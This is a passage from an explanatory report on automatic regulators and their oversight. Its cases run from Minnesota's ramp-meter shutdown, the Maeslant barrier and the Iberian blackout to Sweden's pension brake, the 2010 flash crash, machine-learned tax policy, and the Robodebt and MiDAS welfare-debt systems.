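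Autumn weather and shorter days explain part of the rise in crashes. Based on earlier years, the consultants expected 377 crashes in the second period, so they attributed a 26 per cent increase to the shutdown. Traffic volume fell by 9 per cent, but the parallel streets in the study were no busier. Some drivers travelled earlier or later, and others probably stayed at home or used streets where nobody was counting traffic.

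With the meters off, drivers who had been queuing at them saved about 2.3 minutes on the ramp but lost about 2.5 on the motorway, so a nine-mile trip took about as long as before. People with longer trips lost more time, and almost half of travellers did not normally meet a working meter, so they had no wait to save. The meters had been making some drivers wait so that others could travel faster. The effect also varied by road. The morning drive south on one motorway went from 10.4 to 15.3 minutes, while an afternoon drive north on another took only half a minute longer and became slightly more predictable.

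Cambridge Systematics estimated that metering was worth $40 million a year to the region. Shorter journeys accounted for only $0.25 million of this. More predictable journeys were worth $25.4 million and fewer crashes $18.2 million, while extra fuel cost $8 million. The figure for predictability is the least certain. On the test corridors, motorway times became less predictable by 1.90 minutes and ramp times more predictable by 1.85, so the regional total depends heavily on how the consultants extrapolated a small difference. Without that item, the benefit would still be about $14.6 million, more than five times the meters' annual cost of $2.6 million.

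The department left some meters off, ran the rest for only four hours a day and released cars faster than under the old settings. In autumn 2001, observers saw no queues at the meters in the study area. Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation*, the follow-up study, found that motorway speeds were 5 to 10 per cent lower than in 2000 and that the roads carried 5 per cent less traffic. Crashes in the first seven months of 2001 were 15 per cent higher than in the same months of 1998 to 2000, which supports the earlier finding on safety with data from a different season.

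Support for a permanent shutdown nevertheless fell from 21 to 14 per cent under the weaker system. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) attributes the fall to shorter waits. Another 26 per cent wanted to keep the system as it was, and 60 per cent wanted further changes.

The department then added limiting waits to its goals. It capped them at four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between motorways, and began to introduce timing that responded to conditions on both the ramp and the motorway. *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy* reports that the new method worked overall, but that the strict limit on waits reduced the motorway's performance. The shutdown had shown that the engineers were right about what the meters did, but it could not show how long one driver should wait for the benefit of others, so the department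 had to settle that with the public.

### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from North Sea storm surges. It stands in the shipping channel to the port and stays open in ordinary weather. It closes if forecasts put the water more than 3 metres above average sea level near Rotterdam, or more than 2.9 metres near Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier.

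A computer system called BOS decides whether to close the barrier, using weather data, water levels and flood simulations. It orders a second system, BesW, to flood the docks where the two gates rest, so that the gates float. Machines then push the gates, each 210 metres long, into the channel, where they fill with water and sink to the bottom. Unlike a ramp meter, which can wait for a reading and then respond, the barrier has to rely on a forecast, because it would close too late if it waited for the flood to reach Rotterdam.

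*Lessons learned in the application of formal methods to the design*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, reports that people do not make the decision because an analysis during the design showed that human decision-making in a critical situation would make the barrier less reliable. Leaving the barrier open by mistake could let the sea flood the city, and closing it by mistake could trap water from the Rhine behind it. BOS notifies the harbour control centre before it floods the docks, but if no confirmation arrives in time, it issues a warning and continues without it. When flooding is likely, a Rijkswaterstaat team stands by to monitor the process and can take over manually.

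The barrier has rarely closed in storms. It did so in 2007 and again in January 2018, when, according to Dutch Water Sector, the agency lowered the threshold to 2.6 metres to test the barrier in rough weather. DutchNews' *High tides and storm Pia bring flooding to Dutch coastal towns* (2023) describes the December 2023 closure as the first triggered automatically by high water.

The agency also closes the barrier once a year as a test. The local broadcaster WOS, in *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*, reported that the September 2026 test would stop shipping for more than 15 hours. Testing much more often would be expensive, but a few dozen closures cannot show that a barrier is very reliable. If it closed correctly 30 times out of 30, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be about 10 per cent. Showing with the same confidence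 that it fails less than once in 100 closures would take about 300 closures without a failure, which would take about 300 years at one test a year.

The designers therefore also used formal methods, which describe software in mathematical notation so that people or programs can prove things about it. In the 1990s they specified the functions and data of BOS in a language called Z. They described the order of its operations in another language, Promela, and checked that description with a program called Spin. But Goorden and colleagues note that nobody formalised the script containing the rules for when and how to close. Researchers later took the component that determines whether the water will be too high, compared some of its finished code with the Z specification, and found discrepancies.

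In 2025 Beers, Booy and colleagues published *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, a paper on the software that carries out most of the barrier's movements. They translated the software's design document, with 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a model with about 500 trillion possible states. A program then checked 40 properties that experts expected to hold in every state. One was that the process of opening a dock door finishes only when at least two switches indicate that the door is open.

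Thirty-six properties held immediately, and three more held once the researchers had corrected the wording. Experts had deliberately worded one of those three wrongly to test the method, which detected the error. The remaining property described a function that the design no longer had. While building the model, the researchers also found a real flaw in the design document. If some pumps failed, the software could switch on more of the others than the electricity supply allowed.

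These proofs are much stronger evidence than a few dozen test closures, but they do not cover the whole barrier. They apply to a model of the design, which remains secret, and not to the software now running. The researchers also considered only some water levels and some combinations of failed pumps and valves. BesW only carries out orders, so the proofs do not show that BOS will order a closure at the right time.

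The barrier as a whole is far less reliable than its designers hoped. Goorden and colleagues give a design requirement of less than one chance in 100,000 of failing to close or open when it should, but this probably applies only to the control system. The requirement for the complete barrier was one failure in 1,000 closures. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (de Deugd, 2006) reports that an official assessment found the barrier did not meet this requirement. Harold van Waveren, a senior water-safety adviser, says in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* that the standard is now one in 100.

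Van Waveren told the programme in October 2026 that the barrier's software needs replacing. Few engineers still know the programming languages its designers used, and Rijkswaterstaat acknowledges in a tender document that it has tried several kinds of contract for a new system without success. Van Waveren called software the greatest risk to the country's storm barriers, but added that staff could disconnect it and close a barrier by hand. The designers automated the decision because people were unreliable. Thirty years later the software is unreliable too, and staff can serve as an effective backup only if they practise.

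### How a grid holds frequency and voltage

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, because the lines themselves store almost no energy. In Europe, the current alternates 50 times a second, or at 50 hertz. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Controllers at other stations measure this and raise output in proportion:

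extra output = K × (50 − measured frequency)

On the continental European grid, the stations that hold this reserve supply a total of 3,000 megawatts when the frequency is 0.2 hertz low, so K is 15,000 megawatts per hertz. If the grid loses 1,500 megawatts, the frequency settles about 0.1 hertz below target. It stays there because the stations supply the extra output only while the frequency is low. A slower automatic loop then raises output elsewhere over several minutes until the frequency is back at 50 hertz. If the frequency falls to about 49 hertz, relays start to cut off customers in stages.

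Frequency is nearly the same across the continent, so power stations in Portugal and Poland respond to the same signal without having to communicate. Voltage differs from place to place, which makes it harder to coordinate. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise then. Generators can counteract this automatically, and grid operators can connect large coils, called reactors, that absorb reactive power.

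### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity shortly after 12:30 pm Spanish time. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel that reconstructed the failure and published its final report in March 2026.

The trouble began with swings in power and voltage, which became severe twice between 12:03 and 12:22. Operators damped them by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines in Spain. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which tended to raise the voltage.

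Soon after 12:32 the voltage was climbing again, and small generators began to disconnect. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 megawatts of generation. Larger losses followed in Badajoz, then several other provinces. Within about twenty seconds of the Granada failure, Spain had lost more than 2,000 megawatts. Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused others to disconnect.

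The loss of generation also made the frequency fall. Relays cut off customers to restore the balance, as their settings required, but this left the lines even more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose further. The peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and protective devices opened the alternating-current lines to France. By 12:33:24 the Spanish and Portuguese systems had collapsed. Operators finished restoring the transmission grid in the early hours of the next morning.

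A relay that disconnects a plant at high voltage can correctly protect the plant's equipment and still harm the grid. Suppose that five plants disconnect at 431, 433, 435, 437 and 439 kilovolts, and that each disconnection raises the voltage by 2.5 kilovolts. All five keep running at 430 kilovolts, but at 431 the first disconnects and raises the voltage to 433.5, which disconnects the second, and so on until all five are off. If each disconnection added only 1.5 kilovolts, the voltage would stop at 432.5 and four plants would stay on. Testing the relays one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each relay works correctly in both cases.

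The panel blamed a combination of the earlier swings, weak control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid disconnections. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When they generated less, they also absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high. Operators had to switch the grid's reactors by hand, which was far too slow once the cascade had started. Some plants also disconnected while the voltage on the transmission grid was still within its permitted range. A relay measures the voltage at its own location, which can be higher than on the main line.

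Measurement was also poor. Operators could not observe rooftop solar output directly, so the panel had to infer part of the lost generation from changes in demand. Missing records made it hard to establish why some plants had disconnected.

### Conditions for keeping to a physical target

People can disagree about a target even when it is measurable. Few people in Rotterdam would object to keeping the sea out, and everyone connected to a European grid needs the same 50 hertz. Minnesotans agreed that traffic jams were bad, but disagreed about how long anyone should queue to prevent them. Once the department had accepted a limit on waiting, its engineers could design for it. Even a technical limit can involve such a choice. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, while the usual European limit is 420. The higher limit left little margin before plants began to disconnect.

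A regulator also needs timely readings of what matters. Minnesota's department had good detectors on the motorway but paid little attention to waits on the ramps, so the system looked better to its engineers than to drivers. Averages can also mislead. Drivers reported waits of five to six minutes, about twice the average for the whole peak period. Their reports were in line with what Cambridge Systematics measured in the busiest hour.

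The regulator must be able to act strongly and quickly enough. The Maeslant barrier can withstand a surge of 5 metres, well above the level at which it closes. Spain's grid had equipment that could absorb reactive power, but much of it did not respond automatically to the voltage. Better software in the control room would not have fixed this without changes at the power plants.

Switching a regulator off is the most direct way to find out what it does, but it is an option only where people can tolerate the result. Minnesota's motorways had about 100 more crashes during the test than the consultants expected for the season. Nobody would leave Rotterdam open to a storm surge as an experiment, so its engineers have to combine annual closures of the barrier with calculations and proofs. A grid operator can deliberately disconnect one plant, but has to simulate what happens if fifty disconnect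 at once.

Finally, somebody has to check how regulators affect one another. In Spain, the relays protecting equipment and the relays restoring the frequency each had a sensible purpose, but together they made the voltage problem worse. Grid operators need models that include the settings of other companies' equipment, and the authority to have those settings changed.

### Settling the question in a new domain

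Suppose a water company wants software to control the pressure in a city's pipes. Low pressure leaves people on upper floors without water, while high pressure increases leaks and bursts. The company and the city would first have to agree on an acceptable range and on how often the pressure in any one building may fall outside it, since the citywide average could be acceptable even when a tower block has no water.

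The company could then switch between the software and its existing method, using each for a fortnight at a time in random order. Minnesota had its meters on for one period and then off for the next, so the consultants had to estimate how many crashes were due to the season. Randomising the order over a year would remove most of that problem. Somebody other than the company could read gauges in people's homes to check whether the water reached them. If the software kept more homes within the agreed range without causing more bursts, that would be good evidence for using it in ordinary conditions.

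Engineers would learn little about rare failures from ordinary fortnights, so they would also have to feed the software false readings, shut down a pump and simulate a power cut in which every pump tries to restart at once. They would need to practise running the pipes by hand too. If the staff could not keep the hospital supplied during a planned exercise, the company would not be ready to hand over control, even if the software had performed well.

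## Pensions and markets: regulation when people react to the rule

People respond to the rules that regulate them, which a storm surge does not. They may change what they report, act in anticipation of a rule's effects, or vote to change it. A regulator that would have worked well on past data can therefore fail because people know about it.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, British officials relied on a statistical relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, hoping to use one to control the other. The relationship soon broke down. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, concluded that, in general, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be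 a good measure".

English hospitals are a common example. In the 2000s, the government told them to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the time did not yet count towards the four hours. Christiano's argument about proxies extends this effect to a whole society. But the law describes a tendency, and a target can still do some good. Steven Kelman and John Friedman examined hospital data in 2009 and found that emergency waits had fallen substantially, with no evidence of the side effects they tested for.

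In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's habits depend partly on the policy they live under, so a model fitted to their past behaviour may fail when the policy changes, even if nobody cheats. One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Suppose governments have occasionally surprised companies with a 10 per cent credit, and investment rose each time. An official might then propose an automatic credit that starts whenever the economy weakens. A company about to buy a £1 million machine would now save £100,000 by waiting for the credit. If enough companies waited, they would deepen the slump the credit was supposed to prevent.

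Forecasters can still make predictions under the Lucas critique, but they have to model how people will behave once they understand the rule, as Kydland and Prescott did in their case for rules over discretion. This matters more when people react strongly to the rule.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this reaction mathematically. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank charges higher interest because it expects many borrowers to default, and the higher payments cause some of them to default.

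Let x be the number of defaults the bank predicts per 100 loans, and suppose that the actual number is

defaults = 10 + 0.5x

Each year the bank retrains its model on the latest defaults, so this year's outcome becomes next year's prediction. The table compares this with a case where borrowers react more strongly and defaults equal 10 + 1.2x.

| Retraining | Prediction if defaults are 10 + 0.5x | Prediction if defaults are 10 + 1.2x |
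|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

With the weaker reaction, the prediction settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The model is then perfectly accurate, even though half the defaults come from the interest rates it led the bank to charge. An auditor who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong. With the stronger reaction, each retraining makes the next prediction worse, and the bank would presumably stop lending before the formula reached 100.

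Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth problems, retraining settles if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the penalty for error curves around its lowest point, and β how much the slope of that penalty changes when the model or the data change. If the penalty in the loan example is based on the squared error, retraining settles when the number multiplying x is below 1. They also simulated a lender whose applicants altered their data to get better scores. Retraining settled when applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly.

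A more cautious bank could move its prediction only halfway towards each new result. With 10 + 1.2x, this would slow the growth but not stop it, because every step would still go in the wrong direction. Moving halfway does help when people react against a prediction. Suppose a traffic app predicts a journey of x minutes and drivers avoid the road when x is high, so that the journey actually takes 66 − 1.2x minutes. If the app starts at 35 and fully retrains after each result, it predicts 24, then 37.2, then 21.4, in ever larger swings. If it moves only halfway each time, it predicts 29.5 and then settles at about 30.

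### Sweden's pension brake

People can also react to a rule by changing it, as Swedish politicians have done several times with the public pension. Swedish workers pay 16 per cent of their earnings into the main part of the system, which uses the money for that year's pensions. Each worker has a notional account, which holds no money but grows with average income. Pensions already being paid also follow average income, but grow about 1.6 percentage points a year more slowly, because a new pension already includes that much growth.

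This promise can become unaffordable, for instance if average income rises while the number of workers falls. Parliament therefore adopted an automatic brake in 2001. It depends on the balance ratio:

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer funds) ÷ pension liability

The contribution asset is a year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying in a krona and drawing it as a pension, about 31 years. The buffer funds are invested savings, and the liability is what the system owes to workers and pensioners. Pensionsmyndigheten's *Orange rapport 2025* (2026), the Swedish pensions agency's annual accounts, gives these figures for the end of 2025, in billions of kronor:

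(11,370 + 2,234) ÷ 11,859 = 1.1472

If the ratio is below 1, the brake reduces the growth of both accounts and pensions. Under the current rule, it applies only a third of the shortfall in any one year:

damped ratio = 1 + (balance ratio − 1) ÷ 3

A balance ratio of 0.97 therefore becomes 0.99. If average income rises by 3 per cent, the brake has these effects in its first year:

| | No brake | Current rule | Without damping |
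|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' accounts | +3.0% | +2.0% | −0.1% |
| Pensions in payment | +1.4% | +0.4% | −1.7% |

The brake stays on until accounts and pensions return to the level they would have reached without it. Once the ratio rises above 1, they grow faster than usual to catch up.

Settergren explains in *The new Swedish pension system* that the calculation uses only transactions that have already happened. A minister therefore can't avoid the brake with an optimistic employment forecast. The disadvantage is that the accounts for the end of one year don't affect pensions until the beginning of the year after next.

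### The first cut

The brake's first test came after the financial crisis. The buffer funds lost 21.3 per cent in 2008, and the balance ratio fell to 0.9672. The rule at the time had no damping, so the brake would have taken 3.3 per cent off pensions in January 2010. Slow wage growth was already due to lower them by 1.3 per cent, so the total cut would have been 4.6 per cent.

The ratio became public in March 2009. The five parties behind the pension reform began almost immediately to discuss softening the cut (Sundén 2009, *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*). They proposed valuing the buffer funds at their three-year average of 821 billion kronor instead of their latest value of 707 billion. This raised the ratio to 0.9826. Several agencies objected that the new ratio would measure the system's finances less accurately, and that a temporary fall in share prices would keep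 affecting pensions after it had ended. Parliament passed the change in October, less than three months before the cut was due.

| Change in pensions | Forecast under the original rule | Forecast under the softened rule | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −4.6% | −3.0% | About −3% |
| 2011 | −1.7% | −2.8% | About −4% |
| 2012 | +0.8% | −0.5% | About +3.5% |

The figures for the actual changes come from an index series published by Pensionsmyndigheten. Politicians had postponed part of the cut by softening the rule. Forecasts at the time put pensions in 2012 at 6.2 per cent below their 2009 level under the softened rule, compared with 5.5 per cent under the original rule.

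Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, criticised the brake for exposing pensioners to large shocks. Pensions already rose and fell with wages, and the recessions that slow wage growth also tend to lower the balance ratio, so both cuts arrive together. Retired people have less chance than workers to make up for them.

They also showed that the brake could reward workers. In their example, the normal growth rate is 5 per cent, but the brake lowers it to 4 per cent for two years and a catch-up raises it to 6 per cent for the next two. A worker who starts with 1,000 kronor and adds 100 a year ends up with 1,672 kronor, four more than without the brake, because the higher rate also applies to the new deposits. A pensioner who starts with 100 kronor a year returns to the normal level in the fourth year but never recovers the 4 kronor lost before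 then.

Barr and Diamond suggested limiting workers' accounts to what they would have held without the brake, and applying the brake to only part of the growth in pensions. They also endorsed Alan Auerbach and Ronald Lee's proposal to apply only a fraction of any shortfall each year. Under its damping rule, Sweden now applies one third. Parliament introduced the rule after a cross-party agreement in 2014, and it has applied since 2017. The buffer funds again count at their current market value.

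### The surplus rule

The system's finances then improved. The balance ratio rose from 1.0347 for 2019 to 1.1695 for 2026, which Pensionsmyndigheten (2026) attributes to higher pension ages, growth in the buffer funds and more contributors. *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system* (European Pensions, 2025) reports the agency's estimate that the buffer funds would have to lose about 89 per cent of their value to trigger the brake.

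In June 2026, parliament added a rule for surpluses, which Swedes call the "gas", as in the pedal. If the balance ratio exceeds 1.15, accounts and pensions receive an extra increase:

surplus factor = 1 + (balance ratio − 1.15) ÷ 3

For example, a ratio of 1.18 gives everyone an extra 1 per cent. This also raises what the system owes, which lowers the ratio to about 1.168. Between 1 and 1.15, pensions follow average income as usual, unless the brake is still on from an earlier shortfall.

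The mathematics does not require a threshold of 1.15, and the government's bill, Regeringen's *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (2026), acknowledges that no threshold is obvious. A lower one would give today's pensioners more but increase the risk of braking later. The government also considered the current ratio, because a threshold of 1.10 would have paid out a large share of the surplus at once. The trade union confederation LO (2025) wanted 1.10, arguing that a high threshold could make some generations help build up a surplus without ever receiving any of it. Jönköping University opposed the bill, partly because the brake includes a catch-up while a surplus payment raises pensions permanently.

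The rule applies from 2027, but it will pay nothing at first because the ratio for that year is 1.1472, just below the threshold. Assets were 13,604 billion kronor, about 33 billion less than needed to reach it. The pensioners' organisation PRO already wants a lower threshold, according to Dagens PS's *Pensionen höjs* (2026). Forecasts near the threshold are uncertain. In February 2026 the agency expected no payment in 2028, but by the autumn it expected payments to begin in 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Pensionen 2027* (2026).

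### Failure or supervision?

A critic could say that Sweden's brake failed its first test, because politicians changed it as soon as it was about to hurt voters. Parliament voted for the change less than a year before a general election. If people expect politicians to soften every large cut, the rule loses much of its value as a commitment.

On the other hand, O'Reilly's scheme requires people to review an automatic rule, and the crisis had revealed a weakness, since a pension that follows each year's share prices is hard to live on. The parties made the change openly, agencies could object, and the new formula still reduced pensions in 2010 and 2011. Germany's parliament went further in 2009 by guaranteeing that its formula would never lower pensions in cash terms, although later increases would be smaller to make up for it.

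On balance, the 2009 change was legitimate supervision, but it came at a bad time. Before 2008, the designers could have tested how the rule would respond to a stock market crash and argued about the result when nobody's pension depended on it. A two-year delay before changes take effect, as Kydland and Prescott suggested, would have prevented the late rescue but also forced pensioners to take the full cut. Parliament could instead have decided in advance to allow cuts to be postponed, with a limit on the amount and a date for making it up. The current damping achieves something similar without an emergency vote.

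A better reason for concern is that both the 2009 change and the surplus rule favoured the pensioners of the day. Politicians also influence what the rule measures. Between 1999 and 2001, they moved 258 billion kronor from the buffer funds to the state budget, about a third of the funds' capital. The Swedish government considers those transfers too large in hindsight, because they helped trigger the brake and prolong it. Reviewers should check whether revisions keep favouring the same group, and watch decisions about the funds as closely as changes to the formula.

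### The flash crash

Traders' computers react to each other within milliseconds, far faster than Parliament, which had seven months to react to the pension figures. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 pm in New York, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what followed in a joint report.

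The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. At first, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts. Their programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to sell as well. They passed contracts back and forth, and in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster even though few other buyers remained. The price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent in less than five minutes.

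At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the company's program kept selling for several more minutes. This suggests the pause broke the loop by giving buyers time to return.

Trading in individual shares continued, but many firms had withdrawn because their own safeguards had stopped their systems. With hardly any serious offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below earlier levels.

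Researchers still disagree about the causes. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by trading as they normally did. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the market with large sell orders he meant to cancel. He placed some of them on the day of the crash, but how much he contributed to it is disputed.

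### Do automatic halts work?

After the crash, American regulators introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares. The halts created new problems on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 of them interrupted trading in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

China's experience was worse. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in a main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on the first day it applied and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. The authorities then suspended it. Investors had a reason to sell before a halt stopped them from selling, and this could push prices towards the threshold, which economists call a magnet effect. In 2024,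 Hui Chen and colleagues published a theoretical model showing that the prospect of a halt can lower prices and increase volatility as the market nears the threshold.

In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in share prices stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without the halts, so this evidence is weaker than Minnesota's test of its ramp meters.

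The cases suggest that a short pause works best when programs are reacting to one another and buyers are available at a lower price. A pause is less useful when investors have lasting reasons to sell, and it can do harm if they expect it. The Chicago safeguard was harder to anticipate than China's two fixed thresholds because it responded to signs of a cascade in the waiting orders. Linked markets also need to coordinate their halts.

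### Tax policies found by machine learning

When people's reactions can defeat a rule, designers might first have a computer try many rules on simulated people. The best-known attempt, by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, was published in final form in 2022. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version, describes a small world in which simulated workers gather materials, trade and build houses. A simulated planner sees their incomes and possessions and sets one tax schedule for everyone. The workers learn by trial and error to improve their own lives, while the planner learns the same way to raise a score, such as equality multiplied by total output.

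Every change in the taxes alters the workers' behaviour, which in turn alters the taxes. Perdomo and colleagues studied this problem. Letting the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner joined in stabilised the training.

*The AI Economist* (2021) reports that its planner found the best tax in a simple economy where economists can calculate it. In a more complex economy, the first version's planner improved the trade-off between equality and output by 16 per cent over its baselines. These included a standard method, based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's work, that calculates rates from how much people reduce their earnings when taxed. The planner did better even though the simulated workers learned to dodge taxes by alternating years of high and low income. With human players, its policy only matched the Saez method on that trade-off, though it did better on a measure that gives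 more weight to the poor.

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published in 2022 by Raphael Koster and colleagues, used people's votes in place of the researchers' formula. Four players received unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers used simulated players that imitated people to train an AI system to design rules that would win votes. Human players then tried its rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they preferred.

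The AI system's rule won more votes than equal shares, and more than a rule that returned to each player only what their own contribution had earned. It rewarded players for giving a large share of what they had, so a poor player who gave everything did well, and it returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. The votes defined the goal, so nobody had to write a formula for it, but a rule can win a vote by pleasing three players at the expense of the fourth.

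More recent simulations use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), they play both the planner and a varied population of workers, such as entrepreneurs who dislike redistribution and public servants content with moderate rates. The planner starts from US federal tax brackets and revises the rates after each simulated tax year. It reached about the same social welfare as the Saez method. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language-model planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's. How the methods rank may therefore depend on the simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about the AI Economist, whose advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not acting in ways the model leaves out.

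### From a game to a country

Real taxpayers can hire an accountant, move abroad, work for cash or vote the government out, which the AI Economist's simulated workers could not do. Adding these options would help only if the simulated people used them about as often as real people do. Simulating taxpayers with language models would bring in many more options, but these models learn from what people write about taxes, which may differ from how people behave when their own money is at stake.

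A simulated planner can also ruin its economy thousands of times while it learns, but a government would be experimenting on people who can't start again. And a country has to agree on what the planner should maximize. If that is equality multiplied by output, a rise in equality from 0.5 to 0.6 justifies losing up to a sixth of all output. Many voters would reject that trade-off, and others would accept a larger loss.

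The companion paper *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) calls the AI Economist a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world. Researchers could bring such simulations closer to real use by publishing their forecasts before a tax change, including how much income people will earn and report and how many will move abroad, and then comparing the forecasts with what happens. Past reforms would be a weaker test for language models, whose training data may include the results. A simulation that forecast several reforms better than existing economic models would be useful for comparing proposals. Even then, a government would have good reason to try a new rule in a few regions before applying it to everyone.

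## Welfare benefits: automatic decisions about individual people

Sweden's pension formula changes every pension by the same percentage, so the pension agency doesn't need to know how a particular pensioner lives. But an agency that reclaims an overpayment or penalises a missed appointment has to establish what one person earned or did, and sometimes why. Australia, Michigan and South Africa automated parts of that work, and courts, official inquiries or the agencies themselves later found serious mistakes.

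### Robodebt

The Australian scheme mentioned earlier, popularly known as Robodebt, looked for overpaid benefits from 2015 to 2019 by comparing the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for the year, so the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then lost the job, spent the year's other 13 fortnights on benefits, and reported all of this correctly.

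| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True income | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Averaging falsely shows A$13,000 of undeclared income, or A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. For a single person at the time, the agency ignored the first A$104 of fortnightly income, then cut the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of the next A$150 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore reduce a payment of about A$530 by A$522.60. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to almost A$6,800.

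The annual total is correct in both rows, so checking annual totals would not reveal the error. Averaging is also accurate for people with a steady wage. But people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year rarely have a steady wage, so the method was least accurate for the people the agency used it on.

Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch as a lead and could ask an employer for pay records. They looked into about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the agency instead wrote to the person, who might need payslips from five years earlier to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software used the average to calculate a debt. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

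In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal Cabinet approved the next year did not mention the problem. The commission also heard about people who had killed themselves after receiving demands. It concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

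### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the system could spread them evenly over each week of the quarter. A woman who earned all her wages in January and claimed benefits in February would then appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

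Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also made findings of fraud, which requires intent under Michigan law. It sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. One question was why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and the possible answers included needing the money. If somebody did not reply within ten days, the system could record fraud without an official looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a supposed overpayment of $3,000 could lead to a demand for $15,000. The state collected these debts from people's wages and tax refunds.

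Failing to answer the agency's questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 10 per cent of the people the system flags are guilty, and that 80 per cent of the guilty and 60 per cent of the innocent don't reply. Among 1,000 flagged people, 80 guilty and 540 innocent people will fail to answer. A person who doesn't reply therefore has a 13 per cent chance of being guilty, up from 10 per cent before the questionnaire.

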